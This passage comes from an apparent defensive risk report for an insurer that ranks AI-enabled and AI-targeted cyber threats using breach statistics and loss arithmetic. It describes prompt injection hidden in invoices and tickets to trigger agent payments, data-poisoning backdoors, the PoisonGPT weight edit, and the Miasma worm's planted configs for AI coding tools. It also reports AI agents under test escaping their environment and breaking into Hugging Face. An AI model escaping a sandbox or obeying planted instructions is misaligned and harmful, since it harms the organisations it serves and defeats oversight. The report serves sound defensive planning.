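| Weights or adapter in safetensors | Analysis of the weights | 91.4% of neuron edits in the test by Zeng and colleagues | Backdoors made in other ways; many false alarms |
| Weights in memory | Error-correcting memory | Single flipped bits | A compromised processor or its built-in software |

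## How generative AI changes likelihood and impact

A criminal has to decide whether an attack is worth the money and effort, whereas researchers testing a poisoned document or a backdoored model have already decided to attack. Generative AI changes the criminal's decision for phishing and break-ins as well as for poisoning. Security teams can estimate the change by splitting it into six parts, which is more useful than saying that AI makes attacks "more likely".

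### Six parts of the change

| Part | Question for the team | Place in the expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | What does one try cost the attacker in money and working time? | Attempts per year |
| Number of capable attackers | How many people could now carry out the attack? | Attempts per year |
| Number of targets | How many organisations do they divide their attempts among? | Attempts per year |
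| Success per attempt | How often does a try get through? | Chance that one succeeds |
| Time to detection | How long can the attacker work before someone notices? | Chance of success and loss |
| Damage per success | What does the attacker's success cost the organisation? | Loss |

The first three parts give the number of attempts:

Attempts per year on one organisation = attackers × (yearly budget ÷ cost per attempt) ÷ number of targets

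Suppose that 50 attackers each spend $10,000 a year on attempts that cost $10 each, spread evenly over 5,000 organisations. Each organisation then faces 50 × 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 10 attempts a year. If AI halves the cost of an attempt and doubles the number of attackers, each organisation faces 100 × 2,000 ÷ 5,000 = 40. If AI also doubles the number of organisations worth attacking, each faces 20. Real attackers don't spread their attempts evenly, and they may spend more when attempts cost less. But a larger pool of targets can reduce the threat to each one, unless many of them share a supplier that an attacker needs to compromise only once.

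Time to detection matters only in relation to the attacker's speed. If the insurer notices intrusions after 24 hours, it will usually stop an intruder who needs three days to reach the claims database, but one who needs two hours will have copied the data by then. In July 2026 the UK's NCSC warned that some attack work that once took weeks now takes minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

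Raising four of the parts by 50% each multiplies the expected loss by about five (1.5⁴), so a team needs a separate reason for each increase. The team should also avoid counting one effect twice. If a faster tool lets an attacker make more attempts for the same money, the team should count that gain only in cost per attempt.

### Poisoning and model injection

Language models have made poison text easy to write and harder to recognise as a batch. For their command-running backdoor, Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write documents on 10,000 topics in up to 50 styles, such as forum answers and manual pages. A filter that removes near-identical pages would probably catch few of them. However, the study mainly compared two formats for the poison, so it doesn't show how much the variety helped.

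Writing the text is only part of the cost of an attack, because the attacker still has to get it into a training set or a company's folder. If an attempt costs $1,000 and $200 of that pays for writing, having AI write the text for free cuts the total by only 20%. AI can also help with placement, but nobody has published what that costs.

Generative AI has probably increased the number of capable attackers most for planted documents. Anyone with access to a shared folder can ask a chatbot to write a convincing notice about new bank details. Publishing a backdoored model still takes training data, computing time and some skill. AI coding assistants can presumably supply some of that skill, though this is a guess based on what they do for legitimate developers.

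More organisations now reuse public models and datasets, so attackers have more targets and one poisoned file can reach many of them. Breaches at ordinary software suppliers give an idea of the scale. On 13 November 2026, an attack on a single Japanese marketing service, KARTE, led to data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). A popular model with a backdoor might spread in the same way, but the harm would be less uniform because some customers would never encounter the trigger and others would not have given the model any dangerous tasks.

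It is unclear whether each attempt is becoming more or less likely to succeed. Attackers write better text, but some newer models and system designs resist planted documents better than older ones. Poison may take longer to detect if it reads like ordinary business writing, but no one has compared how long companies take to find human-written and AI-written poison.

The clearest change is in damage, because an agent turns a bad answer into an action. In the earlier example of the false bank notice, the expected loss rose fivefold when an agent replaced the accounts clerk. A team can count the clerk's check under either success per attempt or damage per success, but not both. The warning of 5 December 2026 in the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes how attackers can hide prompts in emails, vendor invoices and customer tickets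 that internal AI tools read. It advises organisations to stop such tools from making payments or changing records without human approval. The warning gives no number of cases, so it is better evidence for how the attack works than for how often it happens.

### Automated break-ins

The evidence is stronger for established attacks. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, describes a rise since September in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs let an AI agent look for weaknesses in a network and exploit them one after another. Developers originally built them for authorised security testing.

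Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports agency findings that fit the six parts well. The attack frameworks are cheap to run because attackers pair them with open models or buy access from illegal resellers. They search exhaustively and adjust quickly when something fails. They are noisy and so easy to detect for now, but the agency warns that future versions may be stealthier. None of the weaknesses they exploit is new, and good security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen.

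The effect therefore varies widely between organisations. A company with up-to-date software and a second login step may see many more attempts but hardly any more successes. If a company has left a forgotten access key on a public server, a much larger share of attempts may succeed, because an AI agent can find in minutes a key that a human intruder might have overlooked for years.

The FBI says the same pattern has occurred in the United States since at least October. The agents alter failed requests within moments, use passwords as soon as they find them, and combine several minor configuration errors to take control of a system. Attackers also take over the accounts that programs use, whose activity blends into normal business traffic. A team that scores each minor error separately will underestimate the risk, because the loss comes from the errors in combination.

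The best single case of AI enlarging the pool of attackers involves stolen passwords. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November assessment by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes a February 2026 attack in which someone with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign. The attacker reportedly broke into devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The devices had weak passwords and no second login step. One case can't show how many such attackers there are, and the same passwords would have worked for a patient attacker without AI.

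ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a news summary, cites a count of 8,427 exposed control panels for ARTEX, the framework that the FBI names. About 90% of them first appeared after the site hosting the code removed it on 8 October. The count is a rough upper limit on malicious use, because some panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, so their time still limits the number of campaigns.

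There is less evidence that AI increases the damage each successful attack does. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks in the NCSC's account caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold for later use, but human intruders cause both. The agency's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), forecasts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not change their goals much. Damage per attack could still grow if easier attacks reach victims with more to lose. In August, US agencies warned of AI-written scripts for attacking Siemens industrial controllers, which run pumps and other machinery, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026). A successful attack on these controllers could damage equipment or injure people.

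### Japan's breach reports for October

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission has published some of the few monthly figures that cover this period. Its table, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) ("recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access"), shows how many reports the commission received from companies.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
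| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate of reports rose fivefold from September to October. The number of attacks may have risen much less, because a company and the contractor that handles its data can both report the same event. If an attacker breaches one cloud provider, hundreds of its customers may file reports. The figures are also preliminary and leave out reports that go through other ministries, including those from finance and telecoms.

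The table also doesn't record how the attackers worked. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) repeats a general belief that AI was behind many of the breaches without identifying which ones. But the timing matches the British and American warnings, so a shared cause is plausible. A security team could use the fivefold rise as the top of a range for intrusions, but not as the central estimate.

Suppliers account for part of the change. Jiji Press cites a survey by MM Research Institute in which breaches at cloud services for businesses stayed below 10 a month until the summer, then reached 52 in November, about a fifth of all the cases in the survey. A company could therefore face more breaches even if attacks on its own network did not increase.

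### Phishing and voice fraud

Phishing is the usual example of an attack that AI has improved, and GAO features it prominently, along with deepfakes (synthetic audio or video of a real person). Mass phishing was already almost free, so the savings from AI matter most for tailored messages, which used to require research and a fluent writer. With AI, an attacker can write to the insurer's accounts team in good English about a real repair firm for little more than the cost of a generic message.

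Measurements of AI's share of phishing are poor. The security company Darktrace (2026) found that 33% of the malicious emails it observed in 2025 had more than 1,000 characters and took this as a sign of probable AI use. Because people also write long emails and models can write short ones, the 33% can't be treated as an estimate of AI's share without a figure for earlier years or a test on messages of known origin.

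A security team can estimate how much more often an attacker's messages would succeed if they were tailored rather than generic. The team can send staff a test message of each kind and compare how many people act on each, though staff who expect tests may be more careful than usual.

With voice cloning, anyone who has a recording of a person can attempt a fraud that once required a good mimic. How much cloning raises the success rate depends almost entirely on the victim's procedures. Success per attempt could rise a great deal if the insurer's staff approve a payment because they recognise the finance director's voice, but even a perfect imitation gains the attacker little if staff always call back on a number they already hold. GAO's two highlighted cases involve stolen passwords and malware, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for voice fraud.

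### More than 100,000 recorded vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit, and most publicly known ones receive an identifier called a CVE number. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November 2026. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. A smaller part may come from changes in record keeping. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, notes that more organisations may now issue CVE numbers.

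According to VulnCheck, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, with 1,363 entries so far this year. If the software that the insurer runs had 300 new flaws last year and 600 this year, the expected number that attackers exploit somewhere rises with the total:

300 × 0.014 = 4.2

600 × 0.014 = 8.4

The insurer has about twice as many dangerous flaws to fix, but the chance that attackers will use any given one is still 1.4%. A team that also doubled its risk score for each flaw would count the increase twice and overestimate the total risk by a factor of two.

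One reason the share hasn't risen is that many of the extra flaws are of little use to attackers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, says that over 90% of the submissions his project received in recent years fell below "high" severity. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports a similar share for flaws found with AI. The amount of public attack code is growing too, but less of it works than the volume suggests. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, writes that VulnCheck had reviewed over 17,800 published exploits and write-ups by mid-August, 87% of the previous year's total. VulnCheck most often rejected code repositories because they contained no exploit.

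An average of 1.4% also hides large differences. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) finds that attackers concentrate on a small set of high-impact flaws. For example, more than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records system, were publicly recorded in November. VulnCheck set up decoy copies of the system, and *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began targeting five of the new flaws within 24 hours. In 23 days, the decoys recorded over 1,000 attacks from only 12 internet addresses. These attacks used eight flaws, two of which dated from earlier in the year.

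None of those eight was in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, though VulnCheck's catalogue had all of them, so an official count can miss attacks already under way. The 1.4% may also rise as attackers exploit more of the flaws published late in the year.

Experts disagree about whether exploitation has grown. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, cites a Google figure of almost 100% growth, which is consistent with the total number of flaws doubling while the share exploited stays the same. But Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, wrote in early November that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discoveries. They may be counting different things, such as the number of flaws exploited at least once and the total number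 of attacks.

The time available to fix flaws is shrinking, though estimates of it differ greatly. VulnCheck's median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports data from the security firm Rapid7. The two figures can't describe the same set of flaws, and Rapid7 presumably tracks a more heavily attacked group. A company that installs updates once a month would fix at least half of the exploited flaws in time by VulnCheck's median, but would be too late for most of them by Rapid7's figure.

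Security teams can find the flaws that matter using four criteria from CISA's June 2026 directive to federal agencies: whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check for an earlier break-in.

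### What defenders gain

AI helps defenders most directly by finding flaws before attackers do. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*, Chichester, an NCSC official, says government teams now find flaws that would have taken weeks or months to find. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month this autumn. Each fix lowers the risk for organisations that install it, but publishing it raises the risk for those that don't, because attackers can use it to find the flaw.

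Finding flaws can outpace fixing them. Since 26 October 2026, the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, hoping that more people will help assess and fix them.

GAO adds that defenders use generative AI to check source code and to sort through large amounts of network data quickly, which should shorten detection time. It also finds no widely accepted criteria for evaluating how well generative AI works for attack or defense. Buyers therefore can't easily convert a supplier's claim of "faster detection" into hours saved, and would do better to time the product on their own past incidents.

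Detecting an attack is of little use if the response waits until Monday. The FBI recommends that systems automatically revoke stolen passwords and isolate affected machines, with staff reviewing the action afterwards. Automatic containment can also cause harm. An attacker loses little if their agent crashes a server, but a defender's agent that wrongly isolates the insurer's payment system causes the interruption it should prevent. This is probably one reason why *One does not simply defend agentically*, an NCSC post from September 2026, argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers.

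The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) lists similar gains in detection, repair and incident response. In announcing the report, the National Academies said AI will probably favour attackers in the near term, by cutting the time and expertise they need, but could strengthen defence in the long run with enough investment. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviewed nine arguments that AI favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concluded that there is no single answer. When a company estimates its own risk, the overall balance matters less than whether it installs fixes faster than attackers can use them.

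### Evidence and inference

| Part | Poisoning and model injection | Established threats |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | Researchers have measured the cost of writing some poison text; the cost of placing it is inference | Agencies report cheaper attacks, without prices |
| Capable attackers | Inference from what AI does for legitimate users | One documented low-skill attacker and a count of exposed tools |
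| Targets | Inference from wider reuse of models and data | Counted breaches at shared suppliers |
| Success per attempt | Laboratory rates, with no comparison before and after generative AI | Plausible for weakly protected systems; no general rate |
| Time to detection | Inference | Shorter times to exploitation; agencies report that current tools are noisy |
| Damage per success | Tests show agents taking harmful actions; the size of real losses is inference | Reports of downtime and footholds; a larger average loss is inference |

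Agencies' warnings deserve weight because they draw on incidents that the public can't see, but they are not independent of one another or of the agencies' own earlier forecasts. In 2025 the NCSC predicted that AI would increase attacks on systems without current security updates by 2027, and the NCSC itself now reports such a rise. Attention to AI may also have led victims and investigators to label more incidents as AI-assisted.

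When part of an estimate rests on inference, the team can give it a range that includes no change. The insurer might multiply its old rate of network intrusions by 1 to 5, taking the upper end from Japan's October figures, and leave its average loss per intrusion unchanged until it has a reason to revise it. It has no earlier rate for poisoned documents, so it has to estimate the number of attempts directly, starting from how many people can write to each folder.

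## What has happened outside the laboratory

Real cases would give the insurer a better starting point than a guess. Tens of thousands exist for ransomware, stolen passwords and unpatched software, but few exist for data poisoning and model injection. Some of the best-known AI incidents were a different kind of attack.

### Four levels of evidence

AI cases are easier to compare if a team sorts them by how far each attack has got. In a laboratory result, researchers make an attack work on systems they control. In a public demonstration, someone carries out an attack on a live product or public website without meaning to do harm. A malicious item found is a harmful file or document discovered in circulation, whether or not it has hurt anyone. Confirmed harm means a victim or investigator has described an actual loss.

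MITRE ATLAS, the public knowledge base of attacks on AI, labels techniques by where they have worked. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and a "realized" one in a real attacker's operation. A team should read the cases behind a label before using it, because one entry can cover several attacks. For example, *Model*, the entry on compromised models, includes both ordinary malware in a model file and tampering with the model itself. A single case of malware could therefore justify "realized" even if no attacker had used altered weights.

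The table gives the highest level for which there is a good public example.

| Attack | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor planted through pretraining data | Laboratory result | The 250-document experiments |
| Takeover of web addresses in a training dataset | Public demonstration | The expired domains that Carlini and colleagues bought |
| Altered weights in a published model | Public demonstration | PoisonGPT, 2023 |
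| Poisoned agent memory | Malicious item found | The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft described |
| Malware in downloads from a model-sharing site | Malicious item found | The Hugging Face campaign of May 2026 |
| Prompt injection | Confirmed harm | Losses that breached companies reported to IBM |
| Malicious files for AI coding tools | Confirmed harm | The Miasma worm, June 2026 |

Mithril Security, a French company, created PoisonGPT by editing an open-weight model to give a false answer about the first Moon landing. It then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name that resembled the original publisher's. The best-known harm from poisoned data came years earlier, in 2016, when Twitter users fed abusive messages to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day.

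IBM puts the average loss from a prompt injection incident at $5.89 million. Companies therefore attribute large losses to the attack, but the average doesn't measure how often it happens.

### Malware on model-sharing sites

Attackers upload malware to the sites where developers download models. In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained harmful code, though some looked like researchers' experiments.

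The more recent example is a campaign that used both Hugging Face and npm, a site for sharing JavaScript packages. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) described it in an advisory on 9 May. The security firm HiddenLayer had found that the attackers' infrastructure overlapped with that of fake npm packages whose names resembled those of real ones. Tech Jacks Solutions relied on news coverage of HiddenLayer's work and advises readers to check the original before acting on the technical details.

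In a second advisory that month, Tech Jacks Solutions linked Hugging Face downloads to ValleyRAT, malware that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. ValleyRAT interferes with the Windows features that security software relies on, so a scan of an infected machine may find nothing. The advisory therefore recommends rebuilding infected machines from clean copies. It also recommends checking every model in use against the official publisher's account.

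These cases show that the threat is real, but not how common it is. A hundred malicious models is a tiny share of the uploads on a site that now hosts more than a million. The insurer's risk, however, depends on the share of downloads that are malicious. That share could be much lower if most people download a few famous models, or higher if attackers imitate those models well. The insurer can at least count its own downloads from publishers it doesn't know.

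The cases also involve malicious code rather than altered weights, partly because scanners look for code. A backdoor in the weights of an obscure model could stay on the same site for years without being counted.

### The Miasma worm

In June 2026, a worm (malware that spreads by copying itself) called Miasma caused confirmed harm to users of AI coding tools without tampering with an AI model. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the attackers first spread Miasma through software packages, then used a stolen account to add files to a Microsoft repository on GitHub, where developers store and share code.

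When a developer opens a project, coding tools such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI read settings from its files. The planted settings made these tools run a program that stole passwords and access keys. The worm then used those keys to add malicious files to other repositories. NSFOCUS counted more than 473 affected package files at over 100 organisations.

On 5 June GitHub's automated defences disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. That figure should not be taken as the number of infected repositories. Disabling them also caused losses, because companies could not use repositories they relied on to build their software.

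Miasma belongs in the risk register under software suppliers and stolen credentials. The attackers had used the same Microsoft account on 19 May and still had working access 17 days later, either because nobody had replaced its key or because the worm had stolen the new one. Miasma is neither data poisoning nor model injection as this report defines them, because the attackers didn't try to change what a model had learned or distribute a model file. One of the four planted triggers, for the Cursor coding tool, was a prompt injection. Another worked in VS Code, an ordinary code editor, with no AI involved.

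The insurer's developers could have become victims just by opening an infected project, even if the company had never downloaded a model. A team that classifies Miasma under "attacks on AI models" would raise its estimate for the wrong threat.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards for the test, and the agents found a way out of the test environment. Both companies thought the agents were looking for solutions to the test, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

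According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the break-in began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's processing software to run code on a server. The attack worked much like a malicious pickle file. Unlike data poisoning, it did not depend on anyone training a model with the data.

Companies that use Hugging Face need to know whether the agents changed any hosted model files. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and verified that its own published software packages were clean. These findings are reassuring but don't prove that no files were changed. Dubach points out that the agents had write permissions, and that access, modification and publication are separate questions. The company's controls blocked 84 attempts to reach stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still accessed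 one secret containing 136 keys.

An organisation that recorded the hashes of its models before 9 July, when the campaign began, can compare them with the files on the site now. A mismatch may only mean the publisher released an update, so the organisation would also have to check the version history. An organisation without earlier hashes has to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

Hugging Face suffered confirmed harm, since the agents reached internal data and credentials and the company had to rebuild servers. There is no confirmed harm to people who downloaded models. As Dubach argues, one unusual test with reduced safeguards can't establish how often such attacks happen. The incident is more useful for estimating impact. The agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for about two and a half days, so a team can ask how many models it would have downloaded from the site in that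 time.

### The survey in which 26% reported data poisoning

In one survey, security managers reported data poisoning almost as often as malware. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* reports that 26% of 3,001 security managers in the United States and United Kingdom said in 2025 that their organisations had been victims of data poisoning. The polling firm Censuswide ran the survey for ISMS.online, now called IO, which sells a compliance platform. IO benefits if companies worry about AI security, which is a reason to examine the figure, though not to dismiss it.

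The sample is large enough that, if it were random, the margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points. But it is unclear what the managers meant by data poisoning. IO describes it as corruption of the data that trains AI systems, which may plant backdoors, sabotage performance or manipulate results. IO's product chief, Sam Peters, described it more loosely to TechInformed, saying that attackers aim to "pollute" data instead of stealing it. A manager using that description might count a damaged customer database, fake product reviews or a failed attempt.

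In the same survey, 29% of organisations reported malware and 27% a cloud breach. Malware can infect any organisation that uses computers, but poisoning requires an AI system that learns from or looks up data the attacker can reach. If only half the organisations had such a system, the 26% that reported poisoning would mean that attackers had poisoned more than half of those systems in a year, which is hard to believe. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* says people had previously thought such attacks more theoretical than widespread.

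IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) points to a much lower rate than IO's survey from the same year. In IBM's report, 13% of breached organisations said that a breach had involved their AI models or applications. That figure covers every kind of attack on AI, so poisoning alone should be rarer. Both surveys can be right only if many of IO's respondents counted events that IBM would not call a breach.

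It is also unclear how the victims would have known about the poisoning. A company might notice a sudden fall in accuracy, find a strange document in its retrieval system or catch an insider changing records. It would probably miss a backdoor, since a backdoored model passes ordinary tests. Yet 86% of respondents felt prepared to defend against data poisoning. Some respondents probably found real cases, while others may have blamed poisoning for a model that performed badly.

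A team that used the 26% as an annual probability, with IBM's 2026 average of $4.99 million per breach as the loss, would get

0.26 × $4.99 million ≈ $1.3 million a year

Taking the survey at face value would put data poisoning near the top of most companies' risk registers because of one ambiguous question. The survey is better evidence that managers think they have been attacked than of how often attacks happen. A useful follow-up would be to ask managers what the attacker changed, how the organisation found out and what the system did differently as a result.

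### What the main breach reports show

For established threats, four large annual reports give much better figures, though each covers a different group of cases. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) analyses more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from almost a hundred contributors, covering November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) covers investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. IBM studied 602 breached organisations. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers attacks in the EU.

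The table compares the first three. Mandiant's figure for stolen credentials comes from SecurityWeek, and IBM's figures for ransomware and phishing come from SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

| Threat | Verizon, share of breaches | Mandiant, share of investigations | IBM, breached organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw as the way in | 31% | 32% | n/a |
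| Phishing | 16% | 11% by voice, 6% by email | Most common way in |
| Stolen credentials as the way in | 13% | 9% | n/a |
| Ransomware | 48% | n/a | 39% |
| Supplier or other third party involved | 48% | n/a | Second most common way in |

The rows overlap, so the percentages can't be added. If an attacker exploited a flaw at a supplier and then installed ransomware on the customer's network, that breach would count in three rows.

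Verizon and Mandiant report similar figures for exploited flaws, which makes those figures fairly trustworthy. IBM puts phishing first, possibly because it interviews victims, who may remember a suspicious email better than a flaw in a server.

In *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, analysed 8,257 incidents from 2025, mainly from open sources. Of these, 51.3% were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Activists often use these attacks to get attention, so open sources will contain more of them than of unpublicised thefts. A company that ranked threats by these counts would put denial of service first. But ENISA considers financially motivated attacks, especially ransomware, the most damaging in the short term, even though they made up only 29.3% of incidents.

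Verizon's figures for finance and insurance would be more useful to the insurer. In that sector, attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 22% of breaches, by phishing in 20% and with stolen credentials in 15%. Third parties were involved in 34%.

None of these percentages is the chance that a company will suffer a breach. They describe how breaches happened at companies that had one. To get a frequency, the insurer has to multiply the share by its own expected rate of breaches. If it expects one every ten years, an invented figure, then

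0.10 × 0.22 = 2.2% a year for a breach through an exploited flaw

0.10 × 0.34 = 3.4% a year for a breach that involves a third party

### Costs of established threats

Estimates of the loss vary even more than estimates of frequency. IBM puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million worldwide and $11.5 million in the United States. Verizon (2026), in an infographic on insurance claims, puts the insurable loss per claim at roughly $60,000 in 2019 and $100,000 in 2024. IBM's worldwide average is about fifty times the 2024 figure.

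IBM's average includes lost business, which an insurance policy may not cover, and a few very expensive breaches can raise that average substantially. The insured companies may also be much smaller than those IBM interviewed. A firm with 40 employees that uses IBM's average will greatly overestimate its losses.

A ransomware attack costs far more than the ransom. In Verizon's data, 69% of victims did not pay, and the median payment was $139,875. IBM attributes about 63% of the average breach cost to lost business and to detecting and escalating the incident. Breaches that involve suppliers cost more and take longer to identify and contain. IBM found that they added $227,250 to the average cost when a supplier or business partner was involved, according to the security vendor Cycode, and that supply chain breaches took an average of 258 days to identify and contain. An attack on one supplier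 can also disrupt many customers at once. Pogorelec describes a ransomware attack on a Swedish IT company that disrupted about 200 municipalities and regional authorities.

Breaches tend to cost more when they take longer to detect and contain. Among the companies IBM studied, breaches contained in under 200 days cost $4.32 million on average, while longer ones cost $5.65 million. The difference may be partly because bigger breaches take longer to contain, but an attack that stays hidden for a year is still likely to be expensive.

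### Counting breaches that involve AI

IBM's figure for breaches of AI models and applications rose from 13% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. This is the best available evidence that attacks on AI systems are becoming more common, although IBM's sample changes every year. The figure doesn't show how many of the attacks were poisoning.

A related cost figure is easy to misuse. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*, reports that incidents involving AI cost $5.33 million on average, compared with $4.70 million for the rest. If the overall average of $4.99 million combines these two groups, the share of incidents involving AI must be

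(4.99 − 4.70) ÷ (5.33 − 4.70) ≈ 46%

This is more than double the 21% that suffered an attack on an AI system, so "involving AI" must cover much more than such attacks, probably including attackers' own use of AI. The $5.33 million isn't an estimate of what a poisoned model costs.

IBM and Mandiant also describe attackers' use of AI differently, though both accounts can be true. IBM classified one in four malicious breaches as AI-enabled, most of them deepfake impersonation or AI-enabled malware. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". An attacker may use AI to write a message or clone a voice but succeed because a help desk resets a password without checking who is calling.

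### Why hidden backdoors may be missing

The breach reports suggest that companies should fix basic security first. Mandiant attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Verizon summarises its advice as "Refinement, not revolution", and found that under 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware it observed involved uncommon techniques. Much basic work remains, since organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, and the median fix took 43 days. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, though the centre publishes a list of basic controls and so has an interest in that conclusion.

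Even attacks on AI often exploit basic weaknesses. Of the companies in IBM's 2026 study that suffered one, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI. This sounds decisive until one compares it with the other companies in the study. Only 40% of all 602 had access controls on AI models and data. If both figures use the same definition, about half of the companies without an AI breach lacked the controls too:

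(60% − 0.21 × 92%) ÷ 0.79 ≈ 51%

The gap between 92% and 51% is still large. It suggests that access controls help but doesn't prove they would have stopped the attacks, because companies with these controls may also be more careful in other ways.

Others think the counts are falsely reassuring. CSO Online's *Poisoned truth* (2026) reports that some security leaders believe data poisoning deserves far more attention than it gets. They have a good argument, because breach reports can leave out poisoning attacks. Verizon defines a breach as the confirmed disclosure of data to someone unauthorised. If an attacker poisoned the insurer's fraud model so that it approved false claims, no data would leak, so the case would not count as a breach even if the insurer discovered it.

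Attacks are also easier to count when the attackers reveal them. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attackers told the victim about the intrusion, as they must if they want a ransom. Someone who has planted a backdoor has good reason to hide it. Ordinary network intrusions that used the stealthy malware BRICKSTORM lasted an average of 393 days, while many companies keep logs for only 90. If investigators can miss an intruder in a network for over a year, they could easily miss a behaviour in a model's weights that leaves no readable trace.

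The lack of known cases sets only a loose upper limit on the number of backdoor attacks, because nobody knows what share of attacks are discovered and made public. If each attack had a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance that none of 29 attacks did so would be 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. The lack of known cases would then be good evidence against there having been dozens of attacks, but not against five. If the chance of becoming public were 1%, even 299 attacks would have about a 5% chance of all staying hidden.

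But the argument that attacks may be hidden can't be used to estimate the risk either, because it would apply equally well to any threat nobody has seen. Most attackers also want something, and the victim may notice that money or data is missing without learning how the attacker got it. The case may then be recorded as fraud or as a breach of unknown origin. A company that adds a large allowance for hidden backdoors to its historical fraud losses could therefore count some losses twice.

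For most companies, the case for fixing basic security first is stronger, because it rests on thousands of observed breaches and many of the same fixes protect AI systems. But the sceptics are right that a lack of recorded attacks doesn't justify estimating the risk at zero. To estimate the risk of a backdoor in a model's weights, the insurer has to start from its own exposure and use a wide range. It can learn more from finding no attacks on its retrieval system, because planted documents are readable. If it has logged every retrieved passage for a year and investigated wrong answers without finding a planted passage, it has a reason to lower its estimate for that system.

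## Methods for ranking AI threats with other cyber threats

The insurer now knows which attacks can reach it and roughly how often the well-recorded ones happen elsewhere. To rank them, it has to describe them in comparable terms and then choose a method. It could use a likelihood and impact matrix, loss estimates with ranges, scores for software flaws, or the priority ratings in a draft NIST profile. Only the matrix and the loss estimates can rank data poisoning and ransomware on one list, and the matrix often gets the order wrong.

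### Writing comparable scenarios

"Ransomware" describes what an attacker does after getting in, while "data poisoning" describes a way of influencing a system. A team can't say which is worse, because neither label includes a victim or a loss. It can compare scenarios that state who attacks, by what route, which asset they reach and what the company loses. These might be four of the insurer's:

| Who attacks | Route | Asset | Loss |
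|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster with a contractor's stolen login | False bank details in a shared folder | The agent that pays repair firms | Payments to the wrong account until someone notices |
| Dishonest claimant | False claims that pass as genuine and become training data | The fraud-scoring model | More false claims paid |
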